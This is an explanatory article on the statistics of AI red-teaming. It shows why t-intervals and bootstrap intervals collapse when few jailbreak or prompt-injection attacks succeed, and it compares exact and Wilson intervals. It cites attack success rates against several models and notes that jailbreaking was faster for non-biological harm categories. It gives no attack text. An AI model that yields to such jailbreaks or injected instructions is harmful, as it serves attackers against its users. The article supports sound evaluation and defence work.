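# Estimating rare failure rates in AI red-teaming from small samples: is the t-test reliable?

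## What does a red-team failure rate measure?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before somebody hostile does. The attackers, human or automated, may try to talk a chatbot into helping with something it should refuse (a jailbreak), or hide instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read and obey (a prompt injection). Some of this work is exploratory, and a single striking failure is enough. In much of it, though, testers now run a set of attacks, count the ones that succeed and report the fraction, usually called the "attack success rate". Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found such a rate in 66 of them. Developers also publish these rates in system cards, which report a new model's tests and safety results.

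A fraction computed from a limited number of attacks is an estimate, so careful testers put an interval around it or run a significance test. The usual formulas use either the normal distribution or Student's t, a slightly wider bell curve meant for averages of small samples. Their justification is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements roughly follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators who report uncertainty at all mostly rely on this theorem. Whether they should rely on it depends heavily on how many attacks succeed, and very few succeed against the best current models. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according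 to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a tracker run by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the lowest prompt-injection figure in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### The rate belongs to a procedure

A trial is one attack attempt, and n is the number of trials. An event is a trial in which the attack succeeds and the model therefore fails, and k is the number of events. The reported rate, k/n, is used to estimate the failure rate p, which is the probability that a trial from the same test procedure ends in an event. If 3 attacks out of 100 succeed, the observed rate is 3%, but p might well be 1% or 6%.

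*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares this gap to the one in a clinical trial. The share of enrolled patients who survive three years describes those patients, but doctors care about it as an estimate for patients who never enrolled.

The failure rate p depends on the whole test setup as well as the model, and the setup can make a large difference. VentureBeat, citing the system card, reported that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before it acts) and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The subject of the request also matters. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *State of Jailbreaks* said that jailbreaking the same model took about 5 hours for a narrow class of biological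 misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, because companies have focused on hardening models against the biological requests.

The rate also depends on settings, and the same setting can raise it for one model and lower it for another. In one test without safeguards, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a rate of 31.5% for the older Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and 17.8% without, but 3.70% for Opus 5 with thinking and 4.30% without. Safeguards around the model also change the rate. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time once the company had added its improved defences. Even details that papers often leave out can have a large effect. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one standard attack against one Llama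 model in six setups that a researcher might reasonably choose, which varied such things as the chat template, the numerical precision and the system prompt. The success rates ranged from 47% to 85%.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Opus 5 that give an attacker a 0.2% chance of success on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Both are valid failure rates, but they use different units, so comparing one kind with the other is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 sampled answers per request in which to find a success, while the old one had a single answer. If each answer independently has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability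 that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The single-answer rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. The same change in temperature can therefore look harmless or alarming, depending on whether success is measured per answer or per set of 49 answers.

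Finally, the measured failure rate depends on the judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a trial was an event. Wan and colleagues had different judges score the same 520 responses, all from one Llama model under one attack. One classifier counted 1.9% of them as successes, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator following a written guideline counted 5.0%. Changing only the judge's cutoff can also shift the rate. With a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. Part of this spread comes from different ideas of harm and part comes from judge error, which an interval computed from k and n does not account for.

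Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to write all this down beforehand as a threat model, with a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful requests to draw from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Once these and the system's settings are fixed, p is a definite number, though it may go out of date. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and adapting them to particular defences, and a rate measured with last year's attacks doesn't show how often this year's will succeed.

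### The binomial model

The binomial model is the standard description of the count k for a fixed procedure. It assumes that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the chances of another, and that they all share the same rate p. Beyer and colleagues model jailbreak tests this way, with one trial for each prompt in the dataset.

Trials can share a common rate even though some prompts are harder to resist than others. If each trial uses a fresh prompt drawn at random from the same population, every trial has the same chance of an event before its prompt is known. But trials are no longer independent when testers reuse a prompt or the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Anthropic's browser tests gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and such attempts are hardly independent.

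The Opus 4.6 figures also show how much real data can differ from the model. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts 98% of the time. VentureBeat reports a measured rate of only 78.6% after 200 attempts, again without safeguards. Some targets must have been much harder to break than others, or the repeated attempts must have been similar to one another.

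Where both assumptions hold, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that p is 1% and the testers run 100 trials. Each trial passes without an event with probability 0.99, so the chance of no event at all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. A single event can fall on any of the 100 trials, and each of those possibilities has probability 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹; together they come to 0.37 as well. Two events can fall on any of 4,950 pairs of trials, which gives 0.18. In general,

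P(k events) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The table adds a second model, with a failure rate of 3%, for comparison.

| Events in 100 trials | Reported rate | Chance if p = 1% | Chance if p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 37.0% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 6.1% | 22.7% |
| 4 or more | 4% or more | 1.8% | 35.3% |

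A tester facing the 1% model is about as likely to report a rate of zero as the correct rate, and roughly one tester in sixteen will report 3%. The expected number of failures, n times p, is useful to track because it can be low even when n looks respectable. Here it is 1. Beyer and colleagues note that commonly used jailbreak datasets hold 100 to 500 prompts and that some papers test on as few as 40. At a failure rate of 1%, 40 trials produce no failures about two times out of three.

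In practice, the tester has the reverse problem: they know k and have to estimate p. One failure in 100 trials is typical for a model with a 1% failure rate, but a model with a 3% rate also produces exactly one about one time in seven, so a tester who sees this result can't confidently rule out either rate.

### Intervals and upper bounds

A confidence interval is a range of values for p that the tester computes from k and n by some rule. The "95%" is a property of the rule. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and applied the rule each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true p. Bowyer and colleagues caution that people often misread the 95% as the probability that p lies inside one particular interval.

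Coverage is the share of intervals that contain p, and it may differ from the stated confidence level. To check it, a statistician picks a value of p, simulates or calculates the possible outcomes, and finds how often the interval contains that value. Coverage varies with p and n, so a rule can work well for failure rates around one half and badly for rates near zero, where a single outcome carries much of the probability. When p is 1%, 37% of 100-trial samples contain no failures. Any rule whose interval for zero failures excludes 1% therefore has at most 63% coverage here. The t-interval is one of these rules because it has no width when k is zero.

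A two-sided 95% interval is usually built so that p lies above the upper limit in at most 2.5% of cases and below the lower limit in at most 2.5%. A one-sided upper bound gives only a value that the failure rate is claimed not to exceed, so at 95% confidence p may lie above it in up to 5% of cases. For the same data, a one-sided 95% bound is therefore lower than the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval, which is really a one-sided 97.5% bound. A system card that gives an upper figure should make clear which of the two it is.

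Safety claims usually rest on the upper bound of the failure rate. Someone deciding whether to let an AI agent read email from strangers needs to know how high its failure rate could be, not just that it is at least 0.1%. An upper bound that is too high may lead the developer to pay for more testing or for a safeguard the system did not need, but if the bound is too low, a system goes into use that fails more often than anyone planned for. For example, if the claimed upper bound is 1% and the true rate is 3%, a million attacks would cause about 30,000 failures when the operator had prepared for at most 10,000.

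Overall coverage doesn't show how often an interval's upper limit falls below the true failure rate, p. A 95% interval can contain p in 95% of repeats and still have its upper limit below p in every miss, so anyone judging a method for safety work has to count those misses separately.

If three testers each run 100 independent trials on the same model, whose true failure rate p is 1%, they could see zero, one and three failures and report rates of 0%, 1% and 3%. None of them has made a mistake, and each has to put an upper bound on p without knowing the others' results. These three outcomes serve as examples for the methods that follow.

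## How does the t-interval fail when few attacks succeed?

In a red-team test, each trial scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the reported rate k/n is simply the average of the scores. The standard interval for an average is the t-interval:

x̄ ± t × s/√n

Here x̄ is the average of the n scores, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiple that depends on n. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how far the average typically falls from the true mean. For a 95% interval, t is 2.78 with 5 measurements, 2.26 with 10, 2.05 with 30 and 1.98 with 100. As n grows, t approaches 1.96, the multiple for a normal curve. The Wald interval for a proportion uses 1.96 at every sample size, and with 100 or more trials the two intervals are almost the same.

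### Where the formula comes from

The multiples come from William Gosset, who published in 1908 under the name "Student". If measurements follow a normal distribution and their true standard deviation σ is known, the average plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√n contains the true mean 95% of the time. In practice σ is unknown, so s is used instead. With few measurements, s is often too small, which makes the interval too short. Gosset worked out how much larger the multiple must be to correct for this, and for normal data his answer is exact for any sample of two or more.

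Bowyer and colleagues explain that the t-interval is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, the estimated variance s² follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, and the two are independent. Normal data meet the independence condition, so a sample with an unusually low average is no more likely than any other to have an unusually small spread.

Zeros and ones are not normally distributed, so the t-interval needs a justification that doesn't assume normal data. By the central limit theorem, if the trials are independent and their variance is finite, the distribution of (x̄ − p)/(σ/√n) approaches a standard normal as n grows. Slutsky's theorem allows s to replace σ, provided that s/σ converges to 1. Together they imply that x̄ ± 1.96 × s/√n has close to 95% coverage in a large enough sample. The t-interval uses a slightly larger multiple than 1.96, which makes it slightly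 more conservative.

Both theorems describe a limit in which the number of trials grows to infinity while the failure rate stays fixed. Neither gives the sample size needed for a good approximation, which depends on the failure rate.

### The case for using it

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for language models. He treats the n questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population and reports the average score, x̄, with its standard error. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error is √(x̄(1 − x̄)/n), and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller argues that the central limit theorem applies to any test whose scores have finite variance and which has "a large number of questions". Anthropic's web summary, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), lists "Use the Central Limit Theorem" as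 its first recommendation and is written for tests with hundreds or thousands of questions.

This advice has clear advantages. One formula handles both right-or-wrong answers and partial credit, and it extends to related questions and to differences between models. In one of Miller's invented examples, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That means about 3,275 right answers and 1,725 wrong ones, which is enough of each for the normal curve to fit very well.

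Much smaller samples can also be enough. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that 30 measurements are sufficient "for moderately skewed data". The rule works at a failure rate of 50%, where the t-interval's coverage with 30 trials, calculated from the binomial formula, is 96%.

Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the central limit theorem for small tests, but they "do not disagree" that it usually works when its assumptions hold. In their title, they advise against using it with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", though they avoid naming an exact cutoff because a large enough sample in one setting is too small in another. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, a study of 24 imaging tasks, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) also found that reliable intervals required anywhere from a few dozen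 cases to several thousand, depending on the task, the performance measure and the way of averaging.

### What zeros and ones do to the formula

When every score is 0 or 1, the average determines the standard deviation:

s² = n/(n − 1) × x̄(1 − x̄)

The independence that Gosset's result requires therefore does not hold. A tester who happens to see few successful attacks gets a low estimate and, for the same reason, a short interval around it. The table gives the results for 100 trials.

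| Events in 100 trials | Estimate | Standard error | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.0 points | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.4 points | −0.8% to 4.8% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.7 points | −0.4% to 6.4% |
| 5 | 5% | 2.2 points | 0.7% to 9.3% |

The negative lower limits are harmless, since a failure rate can't be below zero and a tester can cut them off there without changing the coverage. The first row is a much bigger problem. With no events, every score is 0, so s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Taken literally, this means 95% confidence that the model never fails. A test of three attacks that all failed would give the same interval as the 129 browser scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack. Software can easily hide the problem. Miller notes that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, has a built-in function for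 this standard error. The formula behind it gives zero when no attacks succeed.

The t-interval is barely better when one attack succeeds. The standard error is then exactly 1/n, the same as the estimate, so the upper limit is always about 3/n. With 100 trials the upper limit is 2.98%, so the interval excludes a failure rate of 3%, even though a model with that rate produces exactly one success in about 15% of such tests.

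The same arithmetic makes the t-test unreliable. Suppose a developer sees one event in 100 trials and wants to show that the failure rate is below 3%. The t-statistic is the gap between the estimate and 3%, divided by the standard error, which gives (1% − 3%)/1% = −2.0. According to the t-table, the probability of a value this low is 2.4% if the true rate is 3%, so the developer would declare the result significant. But the binomial formula gives a 19.5% probability of seeing at most one event in 100 trials at that rate, about eight times the t-test's figure. If there are no events, the standard error is zero and the t-statistic can't be calculated.

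The t-interval fails partly because the binomial distribution is lopsided when few failures are expected. Skewness measures this lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetric distribution. For the failure rate observed in n trials, it equals (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the true rate, or roughly 1/√(np) when p is small. At a failure rate of 1%, the skewness is about 1.8 with 30 trials, 1.0 with 100 and 0.1 with 10,000. A single trial at this rate has a skewness of nearly 10, far from the "moderately skewed" data that the 30-measurement rule is meant for. If the rule is applied anyway, 74% of 30-trial tests produce no failures, and the t-interval contains the true rate only 26% of the time.

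Slutsky's theorem doesn't help either, because using it here requires the ratio of s to σ to converge to 1. When one event is expected, the estimated variance is roughly k times the true variance, where k is the number of events observed. The estimate is zero if there are no events, about right if there is one, and three times the true value if there are three.

This also explains why most of the interval's misses are the dangerous kind for safety work, where the true failure rate lies above the upper limit. When a sample happens to contain too few successful attacks, the estimate is too low and the interval is too short to include the true rate. Too many successes make the estimate too high, but they also lengthen the interval, so it usually still includes the true rate.

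### How often the interval contains the true rate

The 63% limit on coverage for 100 trials at a 1% failure rate is one case of a general ceiling. Since the chance of seeing no event is (1 − p)ⁿ, a method that then returns 0% to 0% can't have coverage above

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

whatever it does with the other counts. At the same failure rate, the ceiling is only 26% with 30 trials, and it takes 300 trials to raise it to 95%.

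When n is large and p is small, the binomial probabilities depend almost entirely on the expected event count, np, and the Poisson approximation gives the probability of k events as e⁻ⁿᵖ(np)ᵏ/k!. Multiplying both ends of the interval by n gives k ± 1.96√k, which should contain np. Suppose np is 3. One event gives an upper limit of 2.96, which is too low, while two give 4.77, which is high enough. Eight events give a lower limit of 2.46, which is low enough, while nine give 3.12, which is too high. The interval therefore contains np only when k is between 2 and 8, so its actual coverage is 80%.

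| Expected events (np) | Coverage of the 95% interval | True rate above the upper limit | Ceiling from zero events alone | Trials needed if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 36.8% | 63% | 100 |
| 3 | 80% | 19.9% | 95% | 300 |
| 5 | 87% | 12.5% | 99% | 500 |
| 10 | 93% | 6.7% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 95% | 3.9% | over 99.9% | 2,000 |

When one event is expected, almost every interval that misses the true rate comes from a sample with no events, where the interval collapses to zero. At three or more expected events, most misses come from other low counts, so making an exception for zero events doesn't make the interval reliable. Even at 20 expected events, where the overall coverage looks right, the true rate lies above the upper limit in 3.9% of cases instead of the intended 2.5%.

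The number of trials affects the t-interval's coverage only through the expected number of failures. Suppose one team tests a model with a 1% failure rate 100 times, and another tests a model with a 0.001% failure rate 100,000 times. Both expect one failure, and both have about a 37% chance of seeing none. The t-interval's coverage is 63.3% in the first case and 63.2% in the second. The second team ran a thousand times as many trials and can rule out much lower failure rates, but its t-interval is just as unreliable.

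Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions doesn't solve this problem. He based it on the number of questions needed to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models 80% of the time, which was 969 under his assumptions about how much the scores vary. That calculation assumes the normal approximation holds. In a red-team test with 1,000 trials and a failure rate of 0.1%, the expected number of failures is again one, and the t-interval has 63% coverage.

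Coverage doesn't rise smoothly with the expected count either. With 100 trials and a failure rate of 2.9%, a single failure gives an interval that just includes the true rate, and coverage is 94%. If the rate is 3.0%, the same interval just misses it, and coverage drops to 80%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) computes the coverage of the Wald interval, which stays below 95% across the range of rates and is lowest and most erratic with small samples and rates near 1. The same holds near 0 by symmetry, since a success rate of 99% is a failure rate of 1%.

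Another common rule of thumb requires np(1 − p) to be at least 5. This is better than requiring a minimum number of trials because it accounts for the rate, but 5 is too low. At low failure rates, the rule allows samples with about five expected failures, where coverage is 87% and the true rate lies above the upper limit one time in eight. Testers also have to substitute the observed rate for p, which they don't know. *VoLo* (2026), a robotics paper, cites the rule when it rejects the normal interval for a system that succeeded in 14.3% of 42 trials. That system narrowly meets the threshold, because 42 × 0.143 × 0.857 is 5.1, but the paper was still right to use a different interval.

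*Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests prompt-injection detectors and measures how severe their misses are, sets a stricter minimum. It withholds the severity estimate if a detector has missed fewer than ten attacks. Judging by the table, ten events is a reasonable minimum for a normal approximation, though not for an upper bound. But a strong model may never fail ten times in a test of practical size, so a tester who waits for ten failures would have nothing to report about the models that matter most.

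### The bootstrap has the same problem

A tester who knows the data are skewed may use the bootstrap, which doesn't assume a normal curve. The computer draws n outcomes at random from the n observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and calculates the rate in the new sample. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the rates. Krishnamachari recommends the method for data that don't suit the t-interval, but warns that it assumes the observed sample represents the population.

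A sample without events fails that condition badly. If all 100 observed outcomes are zeros, every resample is also all zeros, and the interval is again 0% to 0% however many resamples are drawn. The bootstrap's coverage therefore has the same ceiling of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one event in 100 trials the bootstrap gives 0% to 3%, and with three events 0% to 7%, so it hardly differs from the t-interval except that its limits are not negative. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per dataset and still found coverage well below the stated level. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and it does not solve the t-interval's problem with rare events.

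Some recent papers recognise that an interval can collapse to zero width. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate computers, drops the Wald interval partly because this happens when the observed rate is 0 or 1. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, resamples whole groups of related attempts and warns that if all groups have the same value, the resulting point interval is "not evidence of zero population uncertainty". *Confidently Wrong*, by contrast, applies the ten-miss minimum only to severity. For the share of attacks that a detector misses, it uses a bootstrap interval from 1,000 resamples, and if the detector missed nothing, both ends of that interval are always zero.

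A careless check can make the collapse look like perfect performance. Suppose a tester evaluates the bootstrap on a stored set of attacks that all failed. The tester draws many small samples from the set, computes an interval for each and checks whether it contains the full set's success rate. Every interval is 0% to 0%, which contains the true rate of 0%, so the measured coverage is 100%. André and colleagues describe this effect and call such intervals misleading because they leave out the uncertainty about outcomes that nobody has observed yet.

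### Intervals over a few repeated runs

Testers often divide their trials into several runs and treat the attack success rate in each run as one measurement. This seems to suit the t-interval better, because Gosset's multiples are meant for small numbers of measurements and a run's average is closer to normally distributed than a single 0 or 1.

Suppose a tester does five runs of 20 trials and sees one successful attack in total. The success rates are 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 5%. Their mean is 1%, the standard deviation is 2.24 points, and the standard error is 2.24/√5, or 1.0 points. 100 separate trials with one success would give the same standard error. The only difference is the t multiplier, which rises from 1.98 to 2.78 and moves the upper limit from 3.0% to 3.8%.

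If no attack succeeds, the larger multiple doesn't widen the interval. All five rates are 0%, so their standard deviation is zero, and multiplying it by 2.78 gives an interval with no width. The same would happen with only two runs, where the multiple is 12.7. If the trials are independent, the chance that no attack succeeds in all 100 is the same however they are divided into runs, so coverage at a 1% failure rate still can't exceed 63%.

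Dividing the trials into runs also creates a new way for the t-interval to fail, because the interval has zero width whenever every run has the same rate. If each of the five runs has exactly one event, every rate is 5% and the t-interval is 5% to 5%, even though 5 events in 100 separate trials would give 0.7% to 9.3%. This often happens when runs are short and events are rare.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, uses this design and reports 95% t-intervals for its attack success rates. The measurements come from training the defence's classifier repeatedly, with four random seeds for the basic version and three for each variant. In one group of nine variants, every variant has an average success rate of 0.00% for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test suite for agents. Rates can't be negative,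 so an average of zero means that all three seeds gave zero, at least to the precision shown. A standard deviation of zero gives an interval of zero width, even though the multiple for three measurements is 4.30.

An interval over training seeds also estimates only how much the result would change if the developers retrained the classifier and attacked it with the same test suite. It leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited set of attacks. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) has a similar design, with five runs of 100 attack prompts for each model, and reports the standard deviation between runs. That standard deviation reflects the randomness in the model's answers and in the attack's search for a successful wording. If the 100 underlying requests are the same in each run, it can't show how much the rate would change with 100 different ones.

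### What the published simulation shows

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods in a simulation. In the simplest version, with independent questions and one model, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. The 95% interval based on the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They used the normal multiple of 1.96, but the t multiple would barely have changed the result at 100 questions. Coverage hardly changed when they repeated the experiment five times with new random draws.

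The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible success rates. It could be this small even if the interval did badly near zero, because very few of the rates they drew were that low. About one in a hundred would be below 1%, and another one in a hundred above 99%. Most of the others lie in the middle, where the normal approximation works well with 100 questions.

Most of the shortfall comes from counts of 0 and 100, where the interval always fails. If all true rates are equally likely, then all counts from 0 to 100 are equally likely too, and each has a 1 in 101 chance of appearing. Even if the interval contained the true rate exactly 95% of the time for each of the other 99 counts, the average would drop to 93.1%. A count of zero turns up about 1% of the time in the simulation, but 37% of the time for a model with a 1% failure rate.

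In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation with other distributions of true rates. The lowest is centred on about 17%, with nearly all of its rates between 10% and 25%, so a test with 100 questions would still produce about 17 events on average. They also simulated 3,000 datasets at each of three fixed rates, 50%, 80% and 95%, and report much the same behaviour as before. The t-interval has the same coverage at 95% as at 5%, so the 95% setting is the closest they came to a rare event. At a 5% failure rate, 100 trials give five expected events, and the t-interval's coverage is 88% by the binomial formula. They tested no failure rate near 1%, where coverage with 100 trials is 63%, almost 30 points below the average in their main simulation.

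## Which intervals hold when only a few attacks succeed?

The t-interval takes its standard error from the observed rate. The alternatives in this section instead use a method called inverting a test. The tester works out how likely the observed count would be at each candidate failure rate, and the interval consists of all the rates that could plausibly have produced that count.

### The exact interval

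Clopper and Pearson, who proposed their interval in 1934, used the binomial formula directly. For k events in n trials, the 95% interval runs from p_L to p_U, where

P(k or more events, if the rate is p_L) = 0.025

P(k or fewer events, if the rate is p_U) = 0.025

With one event in 100 trials, the first equation becomes 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives a lower limit of 0.03%. The second becomes (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025, which gives an upper limit of 5.4%. A rate of 6% lies outside the interval because it would produce one event or none only 1.5% of the time. Three events in 100 trials give an interval of 0.6% to 8.5%.

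Nobody needs to solve these equations by trial and error, because the solutions are quantiles of the beta distribution. Imagine drawing n random numbers evenly between 0 and 1, one for each trial, and calling a trial an event if its number is below p. There are at least k events exactly when the kth smallest number is below p, and that number follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The limits are therefore

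p_L = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

p_U = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

with p_L set to zero if k is zero. Bowyer and colleagues print a few lines of Python that compute both this interval and the Wilson interval with SciPy, a free library.

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time at every failure rate and sample size, provided that the trials are independent and share one rate. To see why, suppose the true rate is p. The upper limit lies below p only if the count is so low that a model with rate p would produce that count or a lower one less than 2.5% of the time. Together, all such counts occur in less than 2.5% of tests. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses p in less than 5% of tests.

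Coverage is usually higher than 95%, because counts are whole numbers and their probabilities rarely add up to exactly 2.5%. At a failure rate of 1%, the interval from 100 trials misses only if four or more attacks succeed, which happens in 1.8% of tests, so coverage is 98%. The upper limit is never below 1%, since even a test with no successful attacks gives a limit of 3.6%.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the exact interval to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The binomial model fits unusually well here because every trial is a fresh sample from the same model with the same settings. They saw no harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The limits jump whenever a harmful answer appears, which is reasonable, although they count it as a shortcoming.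 If the first harmful answer comes on the 100th trial, the 95% upper limit rises from 3.7% to 5.4% because the tester has just learned that the model can fail.

### The Wilson interval

E. B. Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate. It contains the rates that satisfy

|k/n − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and the limits are its two solutions:

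(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(1 − k/n) + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

One event in 100 trials gives (2.92 ± 2.74)/103.84, or 0.2% to 5.4%. Three events give 1.0% to 8.5%.

The new standard error matters most for rates well above the observed one. After one event in 100, the t-test rejected a rate of 3%, using a standard error of 1 point. If the true rate were 3%, however, the standard error would be 1.7 points. The 2-point gap between the observed 1% and 3% is then only 1.2 standard errors, so 3% stays in the interval. The Wilson interval also has a nonzero width when k is zero, because the term z²/4 remains under the square root.

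The Wilson interval's lower limit is too high at low rates, because it relies on a symmetric normal curve and the binomial distribution is skewed at those rates. For one event in 100 trials, the lower limit is 0.177%. If the true rate is just below that, the normal curve puts the chance of seeing at least one event at about 2.5%, but the binomial formula gives 16%. The interval misses the true rate in all of those tests, so its coverage is 84%. More trials move the problem to lower rates but don't remove it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that coverage at a rate of 0.1765/n tends to 83.8% as n grows.

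With 100 trials and a true failure rate of 1%, the Wilson interval has 92% coverage. It misses the true rate whenever there are three or more failures, because the lower limit for three failures is 1.03%. According to Brown and colleagues, coverage in large samples doesn't fall below 92% when the expected number of failures is at least one. They also propose replacing the lower limits for the smallest counts with limits from the Poisson distribution. With 100 trials, this reduces the lower limit for three failures to 0.82% and raises coverage at a 1% failure rate to 98%.

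### Two compromises

The Agresti–Coull interval, introduced in 1998, is meant to be easy to remember. The tester adds about two events and two non-events to the data (exactly z²/2 of each), then uses the Wald formula. The resulting interval has the same centre as Wilson's and is never shorter. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found it the longest on average of the five intervals they compared.

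The mid-P interval is a less conservative version of the exact interval that counts only half the probability of the observed count in each tail equation. The upper limit for one event solves P(0) + ½P(1) = 0.025 instead of P(0) + P(1) = 0.025. This shortens the interval and brings its coverage closer to 95% on average, but coverage is no longer guaranteed to reach 95%. With 100 trials and a failure rate just above 2.95%, for example, it is 92%.

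| Method (95%) | 1 event in 100 | 3 events in 100 | Coverage if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | −1.0% to 3.0% | −0.4% to 6.4% | 63% |
| Exact | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 98% |
| Wilson | 0.2% to 5.4% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 92% |
| Agresti–Coull | −0.4% to 6.0% | 0.7% to 8.8% | 98% |
| Mid-P | 0.05% to 4.8% | 0.8% to 7.9% | 98% |

For one event, all four alternatives give an upper limit between 4.8% and 6.0%, far above the t-interval's 3.0%. Switching from the t-interval to any of them matters much more than which one is used.

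### A guarantee or a good average?

Statisticians have argued about that choice for decades. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which is simpler and performs about as well. Agresti and Coull, commenting on the paper, prefer Wilson's interval for practical work and their own for teaching. For language models, Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact one, which they consider too wide.

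Other statisticians who commented on the 2001 paper disagreed. Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta rejected the premise that covering too often is as bad as covering too rarely, and asked whether anyone would rather hire a fortune teller who is right less often than advertised than one who is right more often. Brown and his co-authors replied that a 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. They argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the data can't support a strict guarantee, and insisting on one makes the intervals longer.

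That reply is partly convincing in red-teaming, where trials are often neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Still, a developer whose models all fail about 1% of the time needs an interval with good coverage near 1%, and the Wilson interval's average coverage over all rates doesn't show how poor its coverage is at the worst ones.

Guaranteeing 95% coverage also widens the interval only slightly when failure rates are low. For one event in 100 trials, the exact interval is 3% wider than Wilson's, and for three events it is 6% wider. Corcoran and Mehta pointed to refined exact intervals, developed by Blyth, Still and Casella, that keep the 95% guarantee with less excess coverage. With 25 trials, these intervals are on average shorter than Wilson's for failure rates below 10%. Brown and colleagues answered that they can be 8% to 10% longer at other rates, but rates near 50% matter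 little to a red-teamer studying rare failures.

The refined intervals are shorter partly because they divide the permitted 5% of misses unequally between the two ends. This is a drawback for safety claims, because the upper limit alone can fall below the true rate in more than 2.5% of tests. The Clopper–Pearson interval keeps misses at each end below 2.5%.

### Which limit does the claim rest on?

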